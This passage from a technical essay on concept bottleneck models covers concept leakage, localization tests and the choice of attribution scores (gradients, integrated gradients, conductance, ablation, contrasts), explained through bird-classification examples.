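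Information theory offers a way to measure this. The entropy $H(y)$ is the average uncertainty about the class, in bits, and the mutual information $I(c, y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $c$ reduces it. Parisini and colleagues compare the information in the learned unit $\hat c_i$ with the information in the true attribute $c_i$. Alshami and colleagues write the resulting score, concepts-task leakage or CTL, as

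$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Take four equally common species, so that $H(y)$ is 2 bits, and suppose that species A and B have yellow throats while C and D don't. The true attribute halves the possibilities, which is worth 1 bit. Now suppose the trained unit always gives these values:

| Species | Yellow throat? | Unit's value | Rounded value |
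|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the unit's attribute accuracy is 100%. But the unit's exact value identifies the species and so provides the full 2 bits of information, which makes CTL 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The head can use this. Suppose the logit of A minus the logit of B is 50 × throat − 42.5. This is 2.5 for an A and −2.5 for a B, so the head separates them perfectly, and the raw gradient score for "yellow throat" is 50. The explanation would then be that the model classified the bird as A rather than B because of its yellow throat, although both species have one.

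Parisini and colleagues ran a small experiment with two yes-or-no attributes, where the class was "yes" if either attribute was present. With a low weight on the attribute labels ($\lambda = 0.01$), the first unit's values came to resemble the class more than they resembled the first attribute. They also revealed the value of the second attribute, which the researchers call interconcept leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that interconcept leakage is always undesirable. It defines task leakage as $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, meaning that the image still provides information about the class once the attributes are known, and argues that this can be useful if well controlled, because a short list of attributes may not be enough to classify accurately. In a ranking, though, the extra information does harm if a named unit carries it, because its effect is credited to the named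 attribute.

One remedy is to pass on only the rounded values. Models that do so have "hard" attributes, while those that pass on probabilities or other continuous values have "soft" ones. In the example above, rounding makes A and B identical and reduces CTL to zero.

However, a name can be wrong even when CTL is zero. A "yellow throat" unit that responds to species A and B rather than to the throat, and outputs exactly 1 or 0, also scores zero because it contains no more information than the true attribute. CTL is also measured one unit at a time, so it can miss information that is useful only when the head combines many units.

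### What CBM-Bench found

Alshami and colleagues tested both problems on the same models. They trained six variants of the concept bottleneck model three times each, all with a ResNet50 base network. Three variants have soft attributes: the standard version (CBM); a concept embedding model (CEM), whose head takes a vector for each attribute; and MCBM, which is designed to limit each unit to its own attribute. The other three have hard attributes: AR-CBM, which predicts the attributes in sequence, and two versions of SCBM, which models how attributes vary together.

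The experiments used three datasets. CUB has 112 species-level attributes. PartImageNet has 24,067 images in 158 classes, and its 40 attributes are parts such as "quadruped head". The subset of Pascal-Part has 4,737 photographs of single objects, with 20 classes and 89 parts.

They also ran the substitution test from SUB on CUB. The last two columns below show how often each model reported the attribute in the synthetic image, and how often it reported the one that attribute had replaced.

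| Model | Attribute values | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Reported the new attribute | Reported the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Soft | 70% | 95% | 28% | 39% |
| CEM | Soft | 73% | 96% | 33% | 48% |
| MCBM | Soft | 74% | 72% | 33% | 41% |
| AR-CBM | Hard | 72% | 96% | 34% | 50% |
| SCBM, amortized | Hard | 73% | 96% | 34% | 48% |
| SCBM, global | Hard | 73% | 96% | 31% | 49% |

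Every model reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. A model that guessed "present" at a fixed rate regardless of the image would report both equally often, so these models are doing something more systematic than guessing. They seem to recognize the species and supply its usual attributes. Alshami and colleagues also suggest that the models memorize a list for each class. The standard CBM's 70% and 95% are almost exactly the scores of the invented reciting network above. Synthetic images may confuse a network for other reasons, but that alone would not explain why the models reported the missing attribute more often. The MCBM average is less certain than the others because its detection rate varied widely between training runs.

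MCBM has by far the lowest attribute accuracy but the highest species accuracy. A badly placed cutoff between "present" and "absent" could explain this, but good classification still doesn't require correct attributes.

The hard models had almost no leakage on any of the datasets. They also scored higher than the soft models on purity, which measures how closely each true attribute corresponds to a single unit. But hard values did not stop recitation. The hard models did little better than the soft models on the substitution test, and they reported the removed attribute about half the time.

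The clearest sign of leakage in the soft models comes from PartImageNet, where many classes share the same parts. A classifier given the true yes-or-no attributes got only about 12% of the classes right, and the hard models got 9% or 10%. The soft models reached between 71% and 75% with the same 40 names, so nearly all of their accuracy must come from information finer than whether a part is present. Some of that information might be harmless, such as how large or visible the part is, but a reader can't learn that from the name "quadruped head". Alshami and colleagues suggest that very high attribute accuracy limits leakage. Here attribute accuracy was at least 98%, yet the soft models still scored about 60 points higher than the classifier given the true attributes.

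Hard attributes make a ranking easier to trust than soft ones do, but only if they are sufficient to identify the class. Gradients are also a poor fit for hard attributes, because the head's derivative, though it can still be computed, describes the effect of a small change in a unit that can only jump between 0 and 1.

### Whether the unit looks at the throat

If a unit detects yellow throats, its value should depend on the throat. Alshami and colleagues test this by making a heatmap for each attribute unit and measuring how much of the heat falls on the right region. If $A^+$ is the positive part of the heatmap and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside, the score, called the energy pointing game, is

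$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum M A^+}{\sum A^+},$$

with both sums running over all pixels. A heatmap that spread its heat evenly over the image would score the region's share of the area, which makes a useful baseline. The table gives the range across the six models for three ways of making the heatmap. The last column averages the region sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for their training images.

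| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% | n/a |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% | 7.3% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% | 5.4% |

Localization is weakest on Pascal-Part, where many of the parts are tiny: an animal's eye covers about 0.3% of the image on average. With two of the three heatmap methods, the models barely beat heat spread evenly over the image, even though five of the six models have attribute accuracy of 96% or 97%. The scores on CUB are better but may not be comparable. The benchmark's list of region sizes covers whole birds in CUB and parts in the other datasets, which suggests that the CUB score rewards heat anywhere on the bird and would credit a "yellow throat" unit that responded only to the tail.

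The choice of heatmap method greatly changes the scores, and even which model looks best. On CUB, guided Grad-CAM raises the standard CBM's score from 28% to 65%. The rankings of the six models under Grad-CAM and input × gradient have a correlation of −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. Six models are too few to make much of the exact correlations, but a localization score from a single method is a poor basis for choosing a model. Localization on small parts is poor under all three heatmap methods.

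Yan and colleagues show that attribute scores can fail to reveal this problem. In their model, each attribute has a map over the image, and the unit's value is the map's average. During training, they used annotated regions to raise the map inside the correct region and lower it elsewhere. They then checked whether a 90-by-90-pixel window centred on the heatmap's peak contained the correct body part. On CUB, it did 98.4% of the time. When they trained the same model without the regions, the figure fell to 17.8%, close to the 16% of the image that the window covers. Average precision for the attributes barely changed, from 32.0% to 32.8%, and species accuracy stayed at 86%.

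The 98.4% figure is somewhat inflated, because in this model the Grad-CAM heatmap is the positive part of the same map that the training shaped. An experiment that altered the images is more persuasive. Across six datasets, removing the attribute's own region lowered its unit's value by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing a comparable region elsewhere lowered it by at most 0.21.

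Annotated regions are expensive, but a few may be enough. With attribute labels and regions for 5% of the training images, or about 200 photographs in CUB, the model still beat the best of the 12 other models at localization by 29 points.

### Checks to run before ranking

The easiest check is whether photographs of the same species ever have different attribute labels. If they never do, training did not require the units to detect the individual bird's attributes, and the explanation "because it has a yellow throat" may only mean "because it is a Common Yellowthroat, and they have yellow throats".

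Attribute accuracy should then be measured against labels for individual photographs, with a separate figure for those that show the attribute. If the unit often fails to detect visible yellow throats, or detects them on birds that lack them, the sentence may describe the bird incorrectly, regardless of what caused the classification.

Real photographs, like synthetic images, can separate an attribute from its species. Female Common Yellowthroats lack the male's black mask, so a "black mask" unit that responds equally to both sexes is probably responding to the species rather than the mask. Photographs of young birds, or photographs that hide the relevant part, can serve the same purpose. A unit that fails this test can still help predict the species, but the explanatory sentence should not present its attribute as something the model detected in the image.

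Covering the throat tests whether the unit depends on it, as long as one also covers a patch of similar size elsewhere for comparison. If the "yellow throat" unit's activation falls only when the breast is covered, the explanation should name the breast instead. If the activation falls about equally wherever the patch is placed, there is no support for naming any part of the bird.

Another useful check for soft attributes is to round every value to 0 or 1 and see whether the predicted class changes. A change doesn't prove leakage, because the head never trained on rounded values and may handle them badly. But if rounding often changes the prediction from species A to species B, and both have the same listed attributes, the model was using the decimals to tell them apart. An explanation such as "because it has a yellow throat" would then name something the two species share and leave out whatever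 separated them.

Names that people attach after training need one more test. A concept activation vector can be tested by retraining it on different example photographs and recomputing the score for the image in question. If the sign changes, the attribute should not be in the ranking. A sparse autoencoder latent can be tested by looking at images that activate it moderately as well as the top 15. If those include both yellow flowers and yellow bellies, the explanation should be no more specific than "because of something yellow".

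## Choosing the score that orders the attributes

Even when every unit's name is accurate, the ranking depends on which score orders the attributes. There are at least half a dozen ways to compute a score, and they can rank the same two attributes of the same photograph in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the scores measure different things. The rest comes from details that don't affect the network's predictions, such as the sign or scale of an internal number, and a ranking shouldn't depend on those.

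### The scoring rules

Here $z$ is the logit of the predicted class, and the "head" is the part of the network between the attribute layer and the logits. An attribute may be a single unit with activation $a_i$, as in the three-attribute bird classifier, or an embedding $e_i$ of several numbers, as in EAT. The $j$-th number of $e_i$ is $e_{ij}$.

The raw gradient score of a single unit is $\partial z/\partial a_i$. For an embedding, EAT adds up the derivatives, $\sum_j \partial z/\partial e_{ij}$. The length of the gradient,

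$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_{ij}}\right)^2},$$

measures how fast the logit changes in whichever direction changes it most. Like the node score in *Beyond Heatmaps*, it has no sign, which is why Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison of methods.

For an embedding, the gradient-times-activation score is

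$$\sum_j e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_{ij}}.$$

Tangseng and Okatani (2019), in *Toward Explainable Fashion Recommendation*, use this rule to explain why a network rates an outfit as good or bad. They describe each item of clothing by its three main colours and by an outline drawing that captures shape and texture. The item feature influence value (IFIV) of feature $f$ of item $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IFIV}_{i,f} = \sum_k x_{i,f,k}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{i,f,k}},$$

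where the $x_{i,f,k}$ are the numbers that represent the feature and $s_c$ is the logit for "good" or "bad". Tangseng and Okatani first divide both logits by 6.77 to make the network's probabilities match its real accuracy. This shrinks every IFIV equally and leaves their order alone.

The paper's introduction describes the score as an average over the feature's numbers, but the formula is a sum, and only the sum estimates what the whole feature contributes. In the simplest version of the system, colour takes up 9 numbers and the outline 2,048, so averaging would shrink the outline's total 228 times as much as the colour's.

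Integrated gradients replace the derivative at the current activations with an average of derivatives along the way from a baseline $a'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0, where every attribute is at its baseline, to 1, where every attribute has its actual value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for pixels and other inputs, and it also works in an attribute layer if one treats the activations as the inputs. The scores add up to $z(a) - z(a')$, the entire difference in $z$ between this bird and the baseline, a property called completeness.

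Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, take the straight path through images instead of activations, for example from a black image $x'$ to the photograph $x$. The conductance of attribute $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \sum_p (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_p}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

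where $p$ runs over the pixels. The right-hand form follows from the chain rule and is easier to interpret. As the photograph fades in from black, the attribute's activation rises and falls, and conductance adds up each small change in activation multiplied by the gradient at that moment.

Conductances also add up to the full change in the logit, but only if every path from the input to the logit passes through the layer. If some paths bypass the layer, the attributes' total differs from the full change by exactly the contribution of those paths.

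A last option is ablation, which sets one attribute to its baseline and measures the drop in the logit, without using a gradient. Several of the other scores approximate this drop.

| Score | What it measures | Cost for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Effect of a small increase | One backward pass |
| Gradient length | Largest effect of a small change in any direction | One backward pass |
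| Gradient times activation | Estimated loss if the attribute went to zero | One backward pass |
| Ablation | Actual loss if this attribute alone went to its baseline | One forward pass through the head per attribute |
| Integrated gradients | The attribute's share of the difference from the baseline | 20 to 300 backward passes through the head |
| Conductance | The part of the change from a baseline image that passes through the attribute | A similar number of passes through the whole network |

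Sundararajan and colleagues give the range of 20 to 300 steps for ordinary networks. An attribute head is usually small, so even 300 passes through it may take less computation than processing the photograph once. With 312 attributes, ablation is practical too. Conductance takes more computation because each step changes the image itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled badly, and they limited one experiment to 100 images. The right-hand form of the formula suggests a faster approximation, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step.

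### Raw gradients describe the class more than the photograph

Many concept bottleneck models have a linear head, $z_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\,a_i + b_c$. The raw gradients are then the weights $w_{ci}$ for every photograph, as in the three-attribute example. A program that ranked attributes by raw gradient would give the same three reasons for every bird it called a Common Yellowthroat, including a female without the black mask.

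Smoothing the gradient doesn't help when only a linear layer follows the activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) derives several scores for this case. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the activations, gives the layer's weights, just as the plain gradient does. VarGrad, which uses the variance of those gradients, gives zero for every concept.

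Gradients in a deeper network vary more from image to image, but they can still be similar for images of one class. For NIWT, Selvaraju and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.817 within a class and 0.076 across classes. They measured these at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network they had trained on 50 kinds of animal. The contrast between the two figures somewhat overstates how little the image matters. If the researchers took each gradient for the image's own class, as NIWT does in training, images from different classes differed both in content and in the logit being differentiated. Taking the "zebra" gradient on pictures of both zebras and otters would separate the two effects. The within-class correlation doesn't have this problem, and it is high enough to make the top few neurons similar for most images of a class.

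NIWT takes advantage of this when fitting the weights for a new species. It has no photographs of the species, so it computes the gradients it needs on random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The researchers found that the content of the picture made little difference. This is convenient for teaching a network a new class, but a score that can be computed almost as well from an unrelated picture is a weak explanation of how the network classified a particular photograph.

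In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues ranked the units of a fully connected layer in VGG-16 by gradient, switched them off from the top, and recorded how fast the predicted class's output fell. Ranking by the average gradient for the whole class worked nearly as well as ranking by the gradient for the individual image. When they ranked pixels instead, using integrated gradients, averaging over the class did much worse than using the individual image. They take this as evidence that internal units capture what a class has in common. Computing the gradient separately for each image therefore added little to the ranking of those units.

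### The same network in different coordinates

A raw gradient also depends on how the network represents an attribute internally. In EAT, the gradient rows for two attributes were (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) for the yellow throat and (1.0, −1.1, 0.2) for the rounded wing, with sums of 0.7 and 0.1. Reversing the sign of the second number in every embedding, and of the weights that the next layer puts on that number, leaves every image's class scores unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. But the gradient rows become (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and (1.0, 1.1, 0.2), with sums of 1.1 and 2.3, so the wing now outranks the throat. Nothing in training favors one sign over the other, so two training runs could easily end up with different ones.

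Neither this change nor any rotation of the coordinates affects the length of the gradient, but rescaling does. If the network represents the rounded wing with numbers three times as large and the next layer divides them by three, the length of the wing's gradient drops from 1.5 to 0.5, below the throat's 0.67.

Multiplying by the activation removes both problems. Let $e$ be an attribute's embedding as a column of numbers and $g$ the gradient of the logit with respect to it. Replace the embedding with $e' = Me$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, and let the next layer undo the change by multiplying by $M^{-1}$ first. The logit as a function of the new embedding is $z'(e') = z(M^{-1}e')$, and the chain rule gives its gradient as $g' = (M^{-1})^{\top} g$. The new score is therefore

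$$e'^{\top} g' = e^{\top} M^{\top} (M^{-1})^{\top} g = e^{\top} (M^{-1}M)^{\top} g = e^{\top} g,$$

which is the old score. This covers sign flips, rotations, changes of scale and any combination of them, as long as $M$ acts within one attribute's embedding. A matrix that mixes the throat's numbers with the wing's preserves only the total of their two scores.

A shift is different. Let $e' = e + b$, with the next layer subtracting $b$ before it does anything else. The gradient stays the same, so the new score is

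$$e'^{\top} g' = e^{\top} g + b^{\top} g.$$

The extra term differs between attributes, so it can change their order. The table shows this with invented embeddings, (1.0, 0.5, 1.0) for the throat and (0.5, 0.2, 0.5) for the wing. For any given image, all four networks produce the same class scores.

| Version of the network | Sum of gradient (throat / wing) | Length of gradient (throat / wing) | Gradient times activation (throat / wing) |
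|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.67 / 1.5 | 0.80 / 0.38 |
| Second number flipped | 1.1 / 2.3 | 0.67 / 1.5 | 0.80 / 0.38 |
| Wing's numbers tripled | 0.7 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.38 |
| First number raised by 1 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.67 / 1.5 | 1.30 / 1.38 |

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that this freedom exists at the final layer of a network. Suppose that two networks give every input the same scores, and that their hidden vectors $h$ and $h_*$ have the same number of entries and are followed by linear readouts without biases. If the hidden vectors span the space and both readout matrices have full rank, then some invertible matrix turns $h$ into $h_*$. If the readouts have biases, a shift is possible as well. The scores therefore don't determine the coordinates of the hidden vectors or, when there are biases, their zero point. The theorem covers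 only the layer just before a linear readout. EAT's embeddings come from earlier in the network, where the same changes are possible but others may be too.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs get the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients with respect to pixels satisfy it because pixels have fixed coordinates. Hidden layers generally don't have them, but labels can fix the coordinates. For example, a unit that training pushes toward 1 when the throat is yellow and toward 0 when it isn't has a definite sign, scale and zero. The lack of fixed coordinates is most serious for embeddings, whose individual numbers have no labels. For a sparse autoencoder latent, zero means that the latent is inactive, but the scale is a convention, so gradient times activation is a safer score than the raw gradient, which changes with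 the scale.

### What zero stands for

Gradient times activation compares the attribute's current value with zero, which makes sense only if zero means that the attribute is absent.

Tangseng and Okatani use a row of zeros to represent a missing item, such as an outfit without a hat. But black is also (0, 0, 0) in the usual colour code, so a black hat would have looked the same as no hat. Its colour score would also have been zero whatever the gradient was, so black could never have been the reason given for a bad outfit. To avoid this, they added 1 to every colour value, which moved the range from 0–1 to 1–2. Even so, with the same gradients, a white hat gets twice the colour score of a black one, and adding 10 instead of 1 would have made the two scores nearly equal. The most accurate version of their system also passes the colours through trained layers before the IFIV formula is applied,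 and a zero in the output of those layers may no longer mean "no hat".

The choice of zero matters even for a linear classifier over named bird attributes. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest attributes and searched for a small useful set. They used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well each photograph matched each attribute. A linear layer on 32 of these similarities identified 60.27% of CUB photographs correctly. They score an attribute by multiplying its weight by its similarity, which for this model is exactly gradient times activation.

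However, all the CLIP similarities are positive, including those for attributes that a bird lacks, and small differences decide the outcome. In their examples, changing a single similarity by 0.03 was enough to correct a wrong prediction. Suppose the average bird has a similarity of 0.20 to both "red head" and "spotted wings":

| Attribute | Weight | This bird's similarity | Score from zero | Score from the average |
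|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red head | 10 | 0.21 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| Spotted wings | 6 | 0.26 | 1.56 | 0.36 |

The score measured from zero ranks the red head first, although this bird matches that phrase barely better than average. Every bird would get most of the 2.10 score, so the ranking mainly reflects the weights, a weakness it shares with the raw gradient. Subtracting the average similarity before scoring gives a more sensible order.

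A similar problem arises when the attribute layer can be read either before or after the function that turns an attribute's score into a probability. In the three-attribute bird classifier, the activations look like probabilities. Applying gradient times activation one step earlier, to the log-odds $\log(a/(1-a))$, would give the throat, mask and bill scores of 0.40, 0.22 and −0.56 instead of 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance that the attribute is present, so the hooked bill's low probability becomes evidence against the class.

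With a baseline of zero, the explanation also can't cite the absence of an attribute as a reason, though a field guide often would. Suppose a species stands out because it has no wing bars, and "wing bars" has a weight of −3 in the head. For a bird with an activation of 0, gradient times activation is 0, so the explanation omits the attribute. If the average bird has an activation of 0.4, the score relative to the average is (0 − 0.4) × (−3) = 1.2, which could rank "no wing bars" first.

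In general, one can replace the activation with its difference from a baseline:

$$\sum_j (e_{ij} - e'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_{ij}}.$$

This score stays the same under a shift or an invertible linear change of coordinates, provided that the baseline is transformed in the same way. Integrated gradients summed over an embedding have the same property, because these transformations keep straight lines straight. Conductance uses only changes in activation, so it needs no baseline in the attribute layer. It does need a baseline image, and a black image is an odd way to represent a bird without a black mask.

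### Saturation and shared credit

Even with a good baseline, a derivative misses the contribution of an attribute whose effect has levelled off, like the throat that stopped mattering above 0.5. This can happen to two attributes at once. Suppose a logit gets one point if a bird has a yellow throat, a black mask, or both:

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b).$$

For a bird with both attributes, $a = b = 1$. The sum is 2, past the point where $y$ stops rising, so both derivatives are zero. The raw gradient and gradient times activation therefore both give each attribute a score of zero, as if neither mattered, although $y$ would be 0 if both were absent.

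Integrated gradients recover the contribution. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both attributes equal $\alpha$, and their sum is $2\alpha$. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_a = (1 - 0)\int_0^{0.5} 1\, d\alpha = 0.5,$$

and $b$ also gets 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the whole of $y$.

Ablating one attribute at a time fails here too. Either the mask or the throat alone keeps $y$ at 1, so both ablation scores are zero. These zeros are accurate, since removing just one of the attributes would not change $y$. They are misleading only if a reader takes them to mean that the pair is irrelevant.

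Ancona and colleagues found a similar difference in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Deleting pixels in the order given by one-at-a-time ablation lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Ablation was better at finding pixels that mattered individually, while integrated gradients captured the combined effect of many pixels.

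Integrated gradients can divide credit in ways that people might not accept. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. But if a class requires both a yellow throat and a black mask, most people would expect an explanation to mention both, and integrated gradients may leave out whichever is more clearly present.

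Gradient scores can also overshoot, which is the opposite of the error that saturation causes. Suppose an attribute adds nothing to the head's output until its activation reaches 0.8, and then adds 10 × (activation − 0.8). At 0.9, the attribute has added 1 point, but its derivative is 10 and its gradient-times-activation score is 9. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give the correct value of 1.

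How often this matters depends on the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with ablation in a large image classifier, using the ten filters each score ranked highest in each of 100 images.

| Score | Correlation with the drop in the logit |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence (average gradient along the path) | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

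They argue that the comparison unfairly favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. This is a fair objection if the aim is to divide credit among all the filters. But ablation does measure what would happen without one attribute, and the contribution score that takes the least compute predicted that best. The correlations are also not strictly comparable, because each score was tested on its own top ten filters.

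Leino and colleagues distinguish attribution, which corresponds to contribution, from influence, which corresponds to sensitivity. They see no reason to require completeness of influence, that is, to require that influence scores add up to the change in the output. But a sentence that begins "this bird got its label because" makes a claim about contribution, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

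### Logits, probabilities and contrasts

So far, every score has explained the logit of one class. Simonyan and colleagues had a good reason to prefer logits to probabilities, but a single logit has a weakness of its own. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor $e^t$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Here $t$ can be any function of the image, as long as it is the same for every class. The derivative of each logit with respect to $a_i$, however, changes by $\partial t/\partial a_i$.

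In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added up the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The modified network gave every image the same probabilities as the original. Grad-CAM heatmaps based on probabilities didn't change either, but those based on logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze".

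The same trick can reorder a list of attributes. In the bird example, adding 3 × mask to every logit raises the mask's gradient-times-activation score from 0.8 to 3.2, above the throat's 1.8, without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

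That is too strong as a description of ordinary networks. Lerma and Lucas point out that training would not remove a common term, because the term has no effect on the loss. For the same reason, training doesn't create one in a linear final layer. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the weights on any one unit sum to zero across classes, so the average weight keeps its random initial value. With 200 species, that average is usually close to zero. A large common term is more likely to come from tampering or an unusual design than from normal training.

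The more common problem is that rival classes share attributes. Suppose the runner-up in the bird example has the logit 2 × throat + 1 × bill. For this photograph, that is 1.85, against 2.8 for the predicted class. A contrast score applies the chosen rule to the difference between the two logits, which here is

$$z_1 - z_2 = 0 \times \text{throat} + 1 \times \text{mask} + 3 \times \text{bill}.$$

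| Attribute | Score for the predicted class | Score for the rival | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow throat | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Black mask | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hooked bill | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.85 | 0.95 |

The yellow throat contributed the most to the predicted class's logit, but it added just as much to the rival class's logit and so contributed nothing to the 0.95-point margin between them. The black mask accounts for most of that margin, so an explanation of why the bird is this species and not the other should cite the mask, not the throat. The raw gradient of the difference would put the hooked bill first, with 3, so the gradient still needs to be multiplied by the activation when comparing two classes.

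A contrast score also solves the common-term problem, since $t$ cancels in the subtraction. The probabilities determine its value, because $z_1 - z_2 = \log(p_1/p_2)$. A difference of 0.95 means the predicted species is about 2.6 times as probable as its rival.

The scores depend on the rival class. Against a species with the logit 1 × mask + 4 × bill, the throat would score 1.8 and the other two attributes 0. The class with the second-highest logit is a sensible default, but the explanation should name it, because a reader who had a different species in mind would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

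The gradient of a probability is itself a blend of contrasts. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_i} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, \frac{\partial (z_c - z_k)}{\partial a_i}.$$

This score weights each rival class by its probability, so it is a reasonable way to explain why the classifier chose a class over all the likely alternatives. Adding the same term to every class's logit does not affect it. When $p_c$ is close to 1, the derivatives become very small, but their order remains meaningful until the computer rounds them to zero.

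Leino and colleagues use a contrast to explain why VGG-16 labelled a picture "sports car" and not "convertible". The unit that mattered most responded to the car's hard top. Without the contrast, the top two units responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible has too. However, they subtract the softmax outputs, so the gradient also depends on other classes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for "sports car", 0.01 for "convertible" and 0.09 for "racing car". In the gradient of $p_{\text{sports}} - p_{\text{convertible}}$, the comparison of "sports car" with "convertible" has a weight of 0.018, and the comparison with "racing car" has a weight of 0.081. The explanation would then mostly concern "racing car" rather than "convertible", a problem that subtracting the logits avoids.

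IFIV uses a single logit as the score, although its network has only two, "good" and "bad". The difference between them would be the natural choice, because it alone determines the classification.

### When the rules agree

If the head is linear and the baseline is zero, gradient times activation, integrated gradients and ablation all equal the weight times the activation. Conductance equals the weight times the change in activation from the baseline image, which is the same if every attribute was zero for that image. The raw gradient differs because it omits the activation. Conversely, Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the contribution methods they compare, the scores in every group of features can sum to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. No method that gives each attribute a single number can describe every interaction between attributes.

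Fel and colleagues show that these scores are equal and optimal when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. They write that layer's activations as approximately $uV^{\top}$, where each column of $V$ is the direction of one concept and $u$ gives the amount of each concept present. With final-layer weights $W$, concept $i$ adds exactly $u_i V_i^{\top} W$ to the logit. They consider three tests. The first removes concepts from the top of the ranking and measures how fast the logit falls. The second starts with no concepts and adds them back. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the fall in the logit with the group's total score. Because the logit is a sum, removing the largest remaining term causes the largest possible fall, so no other ranking can do better. For the same reason, the correlation in the third test is exactly 1.

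Because of this result, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025), a method for comparing concept-based explanations, splits its models at the penultimate layer and uses gradient times activation, the optimal score that is simplest and needs the least compute.

The optimality guarantee is limited in three ways. All three tests set concepts to zero, the same baseline the score uses, so they cannot reveal whether that baseline was a bad choice. They track a single logit, so a shared attribute such as the yellow throat can still rank first. The result also applies to the reconstruction $uV^{\top}$, not to the original activations. For ResNet50, the extraction method that Fel and colleagues prefer had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, so a good deal of the layer lies outside the named concepts and acts as a bypass.

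A quick check for a nonlinear head is to add up the gradient-times-activation scores and compare the total with $z(a) - z(0)$, which takes one extra pass through the head. In a linear model the two are equal. In the saturated example, the scores add up to 0 while the logit changes by 1, which clearly shows that gradient times activation has missed something and that integrated gradients are worth the extra computation. A match is weaker evidence that the individual scores are right. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), gradient times activation gives 1 and 0, which correctly add up to 1, but ablating either input would remove the whole amount. Ablating the top few attributes, singly and in pairs, would reveal this.

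## Selecting the top attributes and wording the explanation

A list of all 312 scores would be too long to read, so EAT keeps the three highest and puts them into a sentence of the form "This bird has A, B and C, so it is D". The wording is the same whether those three attributes account for nearly all of the class score or almost none of it.

### How many attributes to keep

Take two invented birds with contribution scores such as gradient times activation:

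| | Bird A | Bird B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow throat | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Black mask | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Olive back | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other positive scores | 0.5 (10 attributes) | 18.0 (100 attributes) |
| Negative scores | −0.3 | −17.0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 3.0 |

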